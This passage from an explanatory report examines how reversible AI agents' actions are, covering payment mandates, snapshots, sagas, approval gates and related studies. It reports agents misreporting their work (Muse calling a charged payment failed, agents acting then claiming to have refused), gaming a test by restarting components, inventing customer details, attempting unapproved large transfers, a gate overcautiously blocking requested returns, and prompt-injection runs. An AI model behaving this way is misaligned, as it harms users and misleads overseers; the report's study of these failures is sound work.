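| Credit card purchase | Refund or chargeback | The shop, then the banks under the card network's rules | The shop's returns policy, or about 120 days for most disputes |
| Fedwire or instant bank transfer | Voluntary return or lawsuit | The recipient and its bank, or a court | None for a voluntary return, and a legal deadline for suing |
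| Bitcoin transfer | Voluntary return, or a lawsuit if the sender can identify the recipient | The recipient, or a court | None for a voluntary return, and a legal deadline for suing |

As with Snowflake's drop command, the same instruction to an agent, "pay this supplier $5,000", could fall into any of these rows.

### What agent payment systems add

*The Agent With Your Credit Card* (tianpan.co, 2026) explains that card networks assume whoever presents a card is its holder or someone the holder physically gave it to. Software that buys something while its owner is asleep is neither. Several companies have tried to solve this problem, mostly by recording more clearly what the owner allowed.

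*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a payment system that OpenAI launched for its own agents on November 13, 2026. Before each purchase, the user sees the items, the total and the card, and approves with a check such as Face ID. The card network then issues a substitute card number with its own expiry date and security code. Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real number, according to *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026). Shops' fraud filters may still refuse or cancel purchases that the user wanted.

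Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that users keep their card's protection for eligible disputes, while shops keep control of returns. Wallet thus adds a check before the payment and evidence after it, but no new way to get money back. The evidence could even count against the buyer of the wrong printer, because it shows that she reviewed and approved the order.

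OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or time. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) already includes a version of this. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a "mandate" as a digitally signed permission. If the user is present, she signs a mandate for one exact purchase. If she will be away, she signs an "open" mandate that sets constraints, and the agent later signs a "closed" mandate for a particular purchase. The shop and the payment companies then use ordinary code, not an AI model, to check that the purchase meets the constraints.

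Suppose the owner signs an open mandate for a printer costing up to $350. If the agent tries to spend $3,000, the check fails and no money moves. But a $300 purchase of the wrong printer passes, because the mandate proves what the owner permitted, which may be broader than what she wanted.

AP2 also forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate until it has received a signed rejection of its previous attempt. Without such a rule, an agent that wrongly treats a payment as failed may pay twice. Something like this reportedly happened when a journalist asked Muse to book a hotel. Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), an AI-written summary of the journalist's article, states that Muse reported a failed payment although the card had been charged, and that it made two bookings for the same stay. Hotel staff cancelled one, which saved the journalist $408 plus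 taxes and fees.

When a purchase leads to a dispute, the two sides can combine AP2's mandates and receipts to establish what the user allowed and what each company saw. PayPal writes that people and companies, such as the user, the merchant or the card's issuer, are accountable under AP2, not the agent. The specification leaves open how the two sides should use the evidence to settle the dispute. AP2 may make it easier to prove that an agent broke its limits, but it doesn't guarantee a refund.

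### Spent material and injury

A payment changes entries in banks' records, and a second payment can change them back. Physical actions can be harder to undo. If a warehouse robot puts a box on the wrong shelf, it can move the box again. If it drops a beaker, the owner can buy another but cannot recover the spilled contents.

Chemistry gives a clearer example. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023), by Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, describes Coscientist, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers had it plan two well-known types of reaction and write the code for a robot that measures and mixes liquids. Coscientist first used the wrong name for a command to the robot's heating and shaking device, then consulted the documentation and corrected its code. The robot mixed the ingredients, and chemical analysis confirmed that the reactions had produced the intended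 substances.

Coscientist could correct the command as easily as a developer edits a file, but it could not undo the reactions, which joined parts of two molecules into a new one. Running the robot's movements in reverse would draw liquid back into its pipettes without separating the molecules. If Coscientist had chosen the wrong ingredient, the researchers would have needed fresh material to try again.

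Repeating an experiment is a good substitute for undoing it when the material is cheap, but not when a robot has used the last of a patient's tumour sample. The robot makes the same movements in both cases, so a developer who has watched it waste cheap chemicals a hundred times has learned little about the risk to the sample.

An injury may heal, and a court can award money for it, but neither undoes the harm. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a collision.

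The taxi's software was a driving system, not an agent that works through tools, but its mistake was much like that of the agent that moved Gupta's files. Both misread what had just happened and kept acting on that misreading. Pulling over normally makes a stopped car safer, but after this crash it added to the woman's injuries.

### What Dots and Muse can do

Personal agents expose people who have never used version control to these differences. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its Dots agents to subscribers paying $20 a month. Individuals had previously needed a $100 plan. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things on their own initiative, depending on which accounts the user connects. US subscribers on the $20 plan can approve purchases through Wallet. OpenAI also plans to give Dots their own email addresses,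 according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

Meta launched Muse in the US on September 8, 2026. A separate system called Sentinel decides whether to allow each action, block it or ask the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta told Tom's Guide that Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email (*Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online*). When Meta brought Muse to the UK in November, it said that users must approve each purchase separately, even at a shop where they have saved a payment method, as reported in GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Both companies therefore treat purchases as actions that deserve a pause, and Robb's experience suggests that a message to a buyer can deserve one too.

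Agents can also help with compensation. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television its owner recently bought. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the owner approves, starts a refund request, though the shop still decides whether to pay.

The actions Pan calls one-way doors can therefore often be reversed, but a bank, a shop, a recipient or a court usually controls whether that happens. Reversing them costs money, and the chance to do so may expire. A manager at Rubrik, which sells a tool for rewinding agents' changes to files and databases, made a similar distinction in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, warning that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's control are harder to undo.

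Compensation also takes far more work when an agent repeats a mistake. A developer can reverse 200 committed edits with one Git command. If her agent places 200 mistaken orders with 200 shops, somebody has to contact every shop. At 15 minutes each, that takes 50 hours, and some shops will refuse to cancel.

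## The case for making more agent actions reversible

Some actions are irreversible only because nobody has built a way to reverse them. For example, Railway's customers could not undo a deletion made by command until the company added a 48-hour delay. Some engineers want to go much further and change the tools agents use until developers' habit of trying things and fixing mistakes is safe almost everywhere.

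### Why cheaper mistakes allow more freedom

The argument assumes that agents will always make some mistakes. Amjad Masad of Replit has said that coding agents must therefore run on infrastructure where every operation is reversible, according to the yage.ai essay *Make AI More Accurate, or Make Mistakes Cheaper*. He compares this to saving a video game, because a player who can reload is free to explore. The essay contrasts his approach with efforts to make models more accurate, but a company can do both.

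In the example of the $5 check, a way to undo the $50,000 mistake for $50 would cut the expected loss from $500 to $0.50, so the owner could let the agent act without asking her. Without undo, the agent's error rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 to reduce the expected loss by the same amount.

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that people find it easier to judge a result than a plan. They propose that an agent act first and a person check the result afterwards. They concede that this suits some tasks better than others, and that someone producing an audit report might prefer to check the process.

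Checking an agent's actions afterwards is safe only if the user can still undo them when she looks. For actions that can't be undone, Patil and colleagues would limit what the agent can access. They suggest that a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not let the agent deal with her bank.

### Snapshots, delayed deletion and outgoing queues

The simplest design is to take a snapshot, a copy of whatever the agent is about to change. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a component called Chronicle that does this on a personal computer. When an agent asks to overwrite or delete a file, Chronicle first copies the file's contents and details, and records which action prompted the copy. The user can later restore the file with a rollback command. The agent has no access to the copies, so it can't destroy them along with the original.

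By default, Chronicle keeps 100 snapshots for up to 30 days. If it deletes the oldest first and an agent overwrites 150 files in one run, the first 50 copies will be gone before anyone has looked at the result. Keeping every snapshot, however, can take up a lot of disk space. Cline, a coding agent, saves a snapshot after every tool call, and the yage.ai essay mentions a user whose store of snapshots grew to 262 gigabytes.

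A snapshot also covers only what the program taking it can access. Replit hosts its customers' code, databases and running software, so it can save all of them together. Claude Code's "/rewind" command restores files the agent has edited, but not files changed by commands the agent ran, according to the same essay. An agent does much of its riskiest work through those commands.

Delayed deletion replaces a destructive action with a reversible one. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents that repairs failing cloud services. When an agent asks to delete a file, the system moves it to a backup volume instead. The system refuses any action that it can't undo or replace with one it can. The drawback of delayed deletion is that the data stays available to anyone who can reach the backup, which is a problem when someone wants a leaked customer list gone immediately.

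For messages and payments, the equivalent of undo is an outgoing queue. The agent places an email in the queue with a release time, and a separate program sends it then unless somebody has cancelled it. A draft is similar but has no release time, so it waits until a person sends it.

How long to wait depends on how quickly people notice mistakes. The shop owner noticed her agent's mistake after an hour, so a two-hour queue would have given her time to stop the email, while Gmail's 30 seconds would not. But a login code that arrives two hours late is useless, so the shop would need different delays for different messages. As with Gray's list of real actions, the delay helps only if somebody checks the queue before the messages go out.

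### Sagas

Some tasks need several outside companies to act in turn, and no queue can hold back all the steps until the end. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for long tasks like these in 1987, six years after Gray conceded that his travel agent example did not fit the transaction concept. A saga splits a task into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairs every step with a second action that compensates for it.

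*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the idea to agents by pairing each step *T*ⱼ with a compensating action *C*ⱼ. If step *T*ⱼ fails, the system runs *C*ⱼ₋₁, then *C*ⱼ₋₂, and so on back to *C*₁. It works in reverse because later steps often depend on earlier ones, as a hotel booking depends on the date of the flight.

One example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. Suppose the flight to Berlin costs $900 and the Berlin hotel $500, and the train to Cologne turns out to be full.

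| Step | Result | Amount the traveller has paid |
|---|---|---|
| *T*₁: book the flight | Succeeds | $900 |
| *T*₂: book the Berlin hotel | Succeeds | $1,400 |
| *T*₃: book the train | Fails because the train is full | $1,400 |
| *C*₂: cancel the hotel | Succeeds, less a $50 fee | $950 |
| *C*₁: cancel the flight | Fails because the airline refuses a refund | $950 |

The traveller now has a flight to Berlin and nowhere to stay. She was better off before the system began undoing the saga, when she had a flight and a hotel and needed only another way to reach Cologne. Each compensating action was sensible on its own, but before cancelling the hotel, the system should have checked whether it could cancel the flight.

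It could also have booked the flight last, after everything that was easier to cancel, although the fare might have risen by then. Chang and Geng's system saves each booking's cancellation policy and deadline, which it would need for either precaution. According to an essay on tianpan.co about undo buttons for agents, when a compensating action fails permanently, the system should stop and tell the user what remains. Here, that would be a flight she can't return and a $50 fee.

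The same essay advises saving the details of each step's compensating action when the step happens, because they may be impossible to recover later. If an agent changes a customer's phone number, the system has to save the old number at that moment, since a log that contains only the new number can't be used to restore the old one.

### What agent systems have achieved

GoEX was an early attempt to build undo into the software that carries out an agent's actions. It offers two methods for databases. It can hold a transaction open until the user accepts the result, which guarantees that she can roll it back but may make other users wait. Or it can apply the change immediately and have a language model write a second command to reverse it. GoEX tests that command on a small mock database before relying on it.

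For online services, GoEX keeps a table of actions and their opposites, such as sending and deleting a Slack message. If an action isn't in the table, GoEX prompts the model for an opposite and records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong once about each new action. That is reasonable if the error misplaces a file, but much less so if the first attempt involves a large payment. They presented a design and gave no success rates.

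STRATUS provides the best measurements. It gives a failing cloud service a severity score:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are positive, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. Before a repair, one agent records the state of the system. It then runs up to 20 commands and calculates the severity again. The repair stays in place unless the severity has increased, in which case an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. No series of attempts can therefore leave the service with a worse score than it had at the beginning.

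In one example from Chen and colleagues, an agent installs a faulty version of a program, and severity rises from 15 to 30. The undo agent brings severity back to 15.

The rule depends on undo working exactly and on only one agent making changes at a time. It also covers only the severity before and after each attempt. In another example, a successful repair raises severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9. Chen and colleagues treat the 18 as hidden because no other agent sees it, but customers using the service at that moment would, and undo can't recover an order that a customer gave up on.

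To find out how much undo contributed, the researchers ran three versions of STRATUS on 13 simulated failures, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Version | Failures repaired | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed attempt, then try again | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Try again without undoing | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

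Retrying helped little unless the system first cleaned up after the failed attempt. The version with undo spent about $1.27 per repaired failure, while the version that retried without undo spent about $4.03. This supports Masad's view that agents can achieve more when their mistakes are easy to undo.

Thirteen problems is a small sample, though, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. A stronger model might repair more failures on its first attempt and so gain less from undo. On a second set of 18 problems, STRATUS solved nine, but in eight problems it exploited a quirk of the test, in which restarting a failed component made the fault disappear. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not fix real faults.

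The evidence for SagaLLM is weaker. Chang and Geng tested it on four planning problems, such as collecting relatives from an airport in time for Thanksgiving dinner. These tests show whether a system keeps track of a changing plan, but nobody booked or cancelled anything, so they don't measure how often compensation succeeds. Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled a sudden traffic jam correctly, but they report that OpenAI's o1 also produced a workable schedule.

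In a more relevant test, *POLAR* adapted SagaLLM's register of compensating actions and tried it with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Average scores rose in seven of the 18 combinations of model and business. Qwen3-8B, a small model, improved from 0.351 to 0.440 on the airline tasks, but the larger Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.383 to 0.193 on the shop tasks. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, and the adaptation may not work as well as the original. Still, the results suggest that adding compensating actions can make an agent worse at completing tasks.

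In Fokou's main test, Parallax stopped 277 of 280 simulated attacks, or 98.9%. The test measured how well Parallax blocks harmful actions, which it tries first, so the result doesn't show how well Chronicle restores anything. The three attacks that got through illustrate the limits of snapshots. One deleted a temporary file, which Chronicle is designed to restore. Another sent data to an outside web address, and the third listed the computer's environment settings, which can include passwords. Restoring a snapshot can't make disclosed information secret again. Fokou acknowledges that Chronicle can't reverse effects outside the computer and recommends human approval for actions that can't be undone.

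### Undo that erases other people's work

In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy wiped out a colleague's later edits. Keeping more saved copies would make this accident more common, because people would have more of them to restore.

Suppose an agent changes a customer's credit limit from $1,000 to $2,000, and an employee then raises it to $5,000 after a phone call. Undoing the agent's change by writing back $1,000 would also cancel the employee's decision. A safer system first checks that the limit is still $2,000, the value the agent wrote. If it isn't, the system leaves the limit alone and asks a person. The tianpan.co essay recommends this kind of check, but with it, automatic undo is least likely to work on the records people use most.

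STRATUS avoids the problem by locking out its other agents while one is making changes. A lock is practical for a repair that lasts a few minutes, but a business that has to keep running can't lock its customer database for the weeks that may pass before somebody discovers slow corruption.

### Retries that pay twice

Restoring an agent's memory does not undo the actions it has already taken. Suppose an agent books a $400 hotel room for a traveller and then crashes. Its operator restarts it from a copy of its memory saved just before the booking. That copy has no record of the room, so the agent books another and the traveller pays $800.

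Something similar can happen without a crash when an agent asks a bank to make a payment and gets no answer. Either the request was lost, or the bank paid and its reply was lost, and the agent can't tell which. If 1,000 payments each have a 1% chance of getting no answer, and the bank has paid in half of those cases, an agent that simply tries again will pay twice about five times.

The usual remedy is to make the action *idempotent*, so that repeating it has no further effect. The system assigns each intended payment a number and stores that number before the first attempt. It sends the same number with every retry, and a bank that has already processed it returns the original receipt instead of paying again. Gray's system numbered its list of real actions for the same reason. Another tianpan.co essay points out that compensating actions need this protection too, because a refund can also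 time out.

The number that identifies a payment request has to be stored outside the agent's memory. If it is lost when the operator restarts the agent, the agent will create a new one, and the bank will treat the second payment as a separate request. Even keeping the number may not be enough, because a language model doesn't always make the same choice twice. After the restart, the agent might pick a different hotel, which would have no reason to reject the booking as a duplicate. To prevent this, the system has to keep its own list of completed outside actions and show it to the agent before the agent continues.

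Claude Code's "/rewind" can create a milder version of this mismatch. It can restore the conversation to an earlier point, but it doesn't undo the effects of commands the agent has run since. The agent then continues with no memory of having run them.

Research on long-running agents has paid little attention to this kind of recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that carry information from one session to the next. It includes effects on the outside world, such as a partly completed purchase, in what these agents must track. The survey found far more work on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or recovering it, and it calls rollback "the rarest capability". The paper does not present its collection as a complete count, and a capability that is rare in research may be more common in products.

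### Who should carry out the repair

Gupta's agent was a poor choice to repair its own mistake. Vanlightly suggests that recovery may have to rely on people or separate systems, using logs and read-only backups that the agent can't damage.

Chang and Geng's wedding problem shows how a model can lose track of what has already happened. Pat, a guest, was due to reach the airport at 12:40 and collect two friends. When news of a traffic jam arrived at 1:00, DeepSeek R1 wrote a new plan in which Pat was still at the wedding venue and left for the airport at 1:05. A model that makes this mistake during a repair might try to cancel the same booking twice, or leave a booking in place because its new plan doesn't account for it.

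The undo agent in STRATUS avoids such errors by making no decisions. It undoes recorded changes in reverse order, and Chen and colleagues admit that it is "arguably not intelligent". They are considering letting a model choose which changes to undo. That might save useful parts of a failed repair, but it would also rely on the kind of system that caused the damage to reverse it.

Some compensating actions need judgement, such as wording an apology to a customer. But an agent may keep taking more of them. For example, it might cancel a meeting, which notifies the guests, then write to each guest to explain, and then answer their replies. The tianpan.co essay on undo buttons proposes a fixed limit on how many actions an agent may take to compensate for a mistake, after which a person takes over.

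### Whether better undo would encourage more risk

If easy undo makes developers careless, adding more of it could make the problem worse. Supporters of reversibility partly agree, because they expect undo to change how people behave. The yage.ai essay presents this change as a benefit, saying "When reverting is cheap, exploration is bold". It quotes a request for an undo feature in Claude Code that argues users would let the agent attempt more ambitious tasks. Neither source measured whether users did so, or whether they became bolder only where undo worked.

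Better undo might lead developers who supervise agents to plan less, though this is still untested. The best evidence is O'Hara and Payne's finding that people planned less when undo was easy. STRATUS shows a similar effect in agents, though by design. It retried at least once on more than 80% of the 13 problems because its designers had made retrying safe.

In the earlier example, eight of the 1,000 actions were irreversible. Suppose new tools make six of those eight reversible and the other figures stay the same.

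| What the owner does | Total cost with the old tools | Total cost with the new tools |
|---|---|---|
| Never checks | $4,496 | $1,499 |
| Always checks the irreversible actions | $536 | $509 |
| Checks them with the old tools but stops with the new ones | $536 | $1,499 |

Better undo saves nearly $3,000 for an owner who never checks her agent's actions, but only $27 for one who checks the right actions. An owner who stops checking because of the new tools ends up worse off, even though her agent can do less permanent damage. Whether reversibility helps overall therefore depends on how many owners of each kind there are, which nobody has measured.

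A provider could try to get the benefit of reversibility without encouraging risk by not telling customers about its last-resort backups. Railway's offsite backups worked somewhat like this. Because Crane didn't know about them, they can't have made him less careful, but he also spent a day helping to rebuild bookings that Railway could have restored.

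## The case for stopping agents before irreversible actions

Some actions will remain irreversible even with better tools. Another remedy is to make the agent stop before taking them, using approval gates, where an action waits until a person or a checking program allows it. Supporters want more scrutiny for actions that are harder to reverse, so that an agent edits files freely but asks before it sends a payment.

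This works only if someone can identify the irreversible actions beforehand, and if whoever checks them notices the mistakes.

### What it is worth to wait

The economic argument for waiting comes from a problem about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve or develop a piece of land when nobody yet knows which will be worth more. The owner can develop preserved land later but can't undo development. If she expects to learn more in the meantime, preserving the land has extra value because she can still act on what she learns. Economists call this extra value option value, or quasi-option value.

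Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it for two periods. In simplified form:

option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

E stands for the average over everything that might be true. The first term is the average result for an owner who learns the truth before choosing, and the second is the result for one who must choose now, knowing only the averages. The first is never smaller than the second, so option value is never negative. Fisher stresses that this holds even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

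Suppose an agent is about to delete an old dataset. Deleting it saves $10, checking whether anyone needs it costs $1, and there is a 5% chance that someone does. If someone needs it, the loss costs $1,000 when the deletion is permanent, but when the data can be restored, restoring it costs $5 and forfeits the $10 saving.

| | Loss is final | Someone can restore the data |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | −$40 | $9.25 |
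| Check, then delete if nobody needs the data | $8.50 | $8.50 |
| Never delete | $0 | $0 |

When the loss is final, deleting at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −$40.50, while checking first is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = $8.50. When someone can restore the data, deleting at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = $9.25, so the agent should skip the check. By Fisher's formula, the information from the check is worth $9.50 when the loss is final but only $0.25 when the data can be restored, and the check costs $1 either way.

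Whether the check is worth making also depends on the chance that someone needs the data. That chance has to be above about 1 in 1,000 if the loss is final, but above 1 in 5 if the data can be restored.

Fisher adds that postponing a decision is worthless if the decision maker learns nothing by waiting. An agent gains nothing by pausing for a day if nobody looks at its request. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the 1974 argument relied on the assumption that the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption holds for the dataset, since the agent can ask its owner, but less so for an email to customers, because the shop owner may learn how they react only by sending it.

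### Leaving irreversible steps until last

New information can also come from a user who changes her mind while the agent is working. Suppose the shop owner asks her agent to invite 50 customers to an event on Friday and then draft the programme. Halfway through, she moves the event to Saturday. If the agent has drafted the programme first, it only has to change the date, but if it has already sent the invitations, it has to send 50 corrections.

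*Revisable by Design* concludes from cases like this that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". Once the invitations have gone out, even a more capable model would have to send corrections, which only different tools or a different order of work could have prevented.

The paper also proposes a way to handle new instructions. The system looks for the earliest action that conflicts with them and has no exact inverse. It returns to the point just before that action, compensates for what it can, and replans the rest. In 1,008 runs on simulated tasks, an agent using this method produced work about as good as one that started over, while discarding 14.6 times fewer completed steps.

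*Revisable by Design* measures a task's flexibility by the share of available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. This is easy to calculate before the agent starts, but it doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool. If nine of the ten tools meet this standard and the tenth sends email, the task scores 0.9 whether the agent sends one email or 500.

### Labelling tools in advance

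Pan complained that developers give agents a list of tools without distinguishing the ones whose actions can't be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi tried to fix this by labelling 536 tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside software. Sufi later reviewed a sample of 150 labels with help from an AI system.

| Class | How far someone can undo the action | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools | Labels Sufi kept |
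|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | It changes nothing | Act | 333 | 28 of 34 |
| R1 | The user can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify | 31 | 1 of 31 |
| R2 | A second action makes up for it at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | 18 | 5 of 16 |
| R3 | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 | 11 of 33 |
| R4 | Nobody can recall it or make up for it | Never act alone | 115 | 30 of 34 |

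Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (57%) are in the irreversible class. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of calls are irreversible is much lower, but it counts calls rather than tools, and an agent may read files hundreds of times for each message it sends. Waghmare and Sufi also label each tool by the worst it can do and put any tool they don't recognise in R4.

Sufi rated 148 tools and left two unrated for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the original labels for 75 of the 148 (50.7%). He rated 67 tools as harder to undo than their labels indicated and six as easier. The sample included every tool in R1 and R2, where he disagreed most, so agreement across all 536 tools would probably be higher. The review wasn't independent, because Sufi is a coauthor and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them.

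Many of the disagreements would make no practical difference. Waghmare and Sufi's software requires approval for R2, R3 and R4 alike, so moving a tool from R3 to R4 doesn't change whether the agent has to ask. By the review's counts, 38 of the 148 ratings would have changed that. Thirty of those were for tools labeled R1, the level for exact restoration, so an approval gate that relied on the original labels would have let the agent use them without asking.

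Makers of MCP tools can also mark them as read-only or destructive, and a gate could rely on those marks instead. Waghmare and Sufi compared the marks on 481 tools with labels they had assigned themselves. A gate relying on the marks would have let an agent use 20 tools without approval where the labels required it, and would have required approval for 41 where the labels didn't. The marks also can't show that an action is compensable, and the MCP standard warns against trusting them unless the tool comes from a trusted source.

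### How the labels held up in recovery tests

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether the promised recovery worked. Besides the file and database tests described earlier, they tested six Git and SQLite tools in 16 situations.

Committing a change in Git had an R1 label, and in the ordinary case the standard undo command restored everything the researchers measured. When the agent committed in the middle of a merge, which combines two lines of work, the command restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was under way. If a colleague had made another commit after the agent's, the command undid the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on the disk.

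A simple check prevented that mistake. The researchers' program checked that the agent's commit was still the latest before undoing anything, and left the history alone if it wasn't. A similar check worked in SQLite. The program saved the old value of a database row and later restored it only if nobody had changed that row since, so edits to other rows didn't prevent the undo.

Closing a browser tab gave the least predictable results, so no single label for "close tab" could be right in every case. The researchers typed a draft into a web page, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's own command. In Chromium and Firefox, the text came back if the page used a plain text box. In Safari, it came back only if the page had been saving the draft itself. All three browsers lost unsaved text in editors with formatting.

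These tests used small, made-up files and databases chosen to probe particular claims, so they don't show how often recovery fails in practice. But, as with Snowflake's drop command, whether an action can be reversed can depend on facts a label can't contain, such as whether a merge is in progress. A gate can look up some of those facts just before the action. Where it can't, it has to treat the action as irreversible and ask for approval, which adds interruptions.

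### How often a gate would have paused

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, and counted where different rules would have paused the agent. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent would read. The other 1,209 were ordinary tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. In 29 of the runs where an attack succeeded, the researchers could identify the action that carried it out.

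| When the agent has to ask | Attack actions caught | Pauses in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Before any action that changes something | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| By class, treating web visits as a possible leak | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |
| By class, treating web visits as ordinary reading | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |

The class-based gate caught all 29 attack actions, while a gate that pauses before every change caught 18. The difference came from one rule rather than from the classes. The class-based gate paused before web requests if the agent had already read something, because a web request can carry stolen data out in its address. With that rule turned off, it caught the same 18 actions as the other gate.

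The classes also prevented few interruptions. When web visits counted as ordinary reading, the class-based gate paused only four fewer times than the simple rule. Almost everything an agent could change in these tests was a booking, an order, a payment or a message, and hardly any of those were in R1. Saving a copy of a file before the agent changed it removed only one pause.

This result is disappointing for anyone hoping to interrupt people less by asking only about actions that are hard to undo. It may not hold for coding agents, which spend much of their time on files protected by version control. The replay also couldn't show what a person would have done at each pause.

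### Searching for a way back first

*POLAR* describes a gate that searches for a way to undo an action before allowing it, rather than giving each tool a fixed label. A person first writes down which tools reverse which others and under what conditions. When the agent proposes an action, the gate looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it and scores each step between 0 and 1.

A step that restores the earlier state exactly gets a score equal to the author's confidence in it. If the step only compensates, the gate lowers the score by the share lost, for example to a cancellation fee. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 10%, the score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. An irreversible effect scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate refuses any sequence that scores below 0.80.

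Unlike a bare label, the proposed undo steps can be inspected by the developer to see which is weakest. But the gate doesn't test the steps, and if an author forgets to list an irreversible effect, the gate may approve an action it should refuse.

The researchers tested the gate on the same customer-service tasks as their adaptation of SagaLLM, with similarly mixed results. Average scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.351 to 0.462 on airline tasks, but Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.383 to 0.173 on shop tasks. In the shop tasks, the gate often blocked returns and exchanges because it classified them as effects on the outside world, even though customers may have requested them.

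Another experiment casts doubt on the gains. The researchers removed every airline rule except those for exact inverses. The airline had none, so the gate refused nearly all changes. Qwen3-8B still improved by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full gate. Looking for a way to undo actions may therefore have added nothing beyond the benefit of stopping a weak agent from acting.

### Whether agents stop on their own

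A gate would matter less if agents could tell when to stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a task the agent should carry out and a version with one detail changed so that the agent should refuse or ask a question. For example, an agent has to write a briefing on the approved 2024 version of a document, but in the altered task, the official registry gives the year as 2025.

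An agent earns credit only if it gets both versions in a pair right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting both right in 59.5% of pairs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act but only 59.1% of those where they should stop. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at stopping than at acting.

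The agents were no more cautious when an action would change something. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved making a change and 61.8% of those that only involved finding information. In one task, the user wanted a flight cancelled and another booked, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. Three models tried to make a simulated transfer of $5 million, which failed only because the account didn't have enough money.

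In 2.6% of the cases where it should have stopped, the agent acted and then told the user it had refused. A user who relied on that report wouldn't know there was anything to undo. As in Wang and colleagues' reconstructions, many agents had the information they needed. In 74% of the failures where the problem emerged during the work, the agent had already received the evidence.

The models all date from May 2026 or earlier. AI companies have since released stronger ones, but better models alone may not solve the problem. Claude and Gemini models improved at stopping from one generation to the next, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at stopping.

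### What agents do after a gate stops them

Blocking a bad action prevents harm but doesn't complete the task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on simulated airline and shop tasks, with and without a verifier. The verifier was the same model as the agent, instructed to check each action against the rules. If it rejected an action, the agent could try again, but after three rejections in a row the system let the last attempt through.

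With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the actions that broke the rules. The agent completed 21.2% of the tasks without the verifier and 21.5% with it, but only 0.6% with the verifier and without breaking a rule. Most violations in the shop tasks involved made-up details. When one customer declined to identify himself, the agent tried the name "John Doe" and the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted them. A verifier that only reads text has trouble distinguishing an invented customer number from a real one. Sah and colleagues recommend ordinary code that rejects any number the agent didn't obtain from an earlier step.

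The verifier didn't make the agents much worse at their tasks, but runs with planning and checking used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. In nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find an acceptable alternative. The models had 9 and 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the ones most people use for agents, and larger models may recover more often.

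### People who approve almost everything

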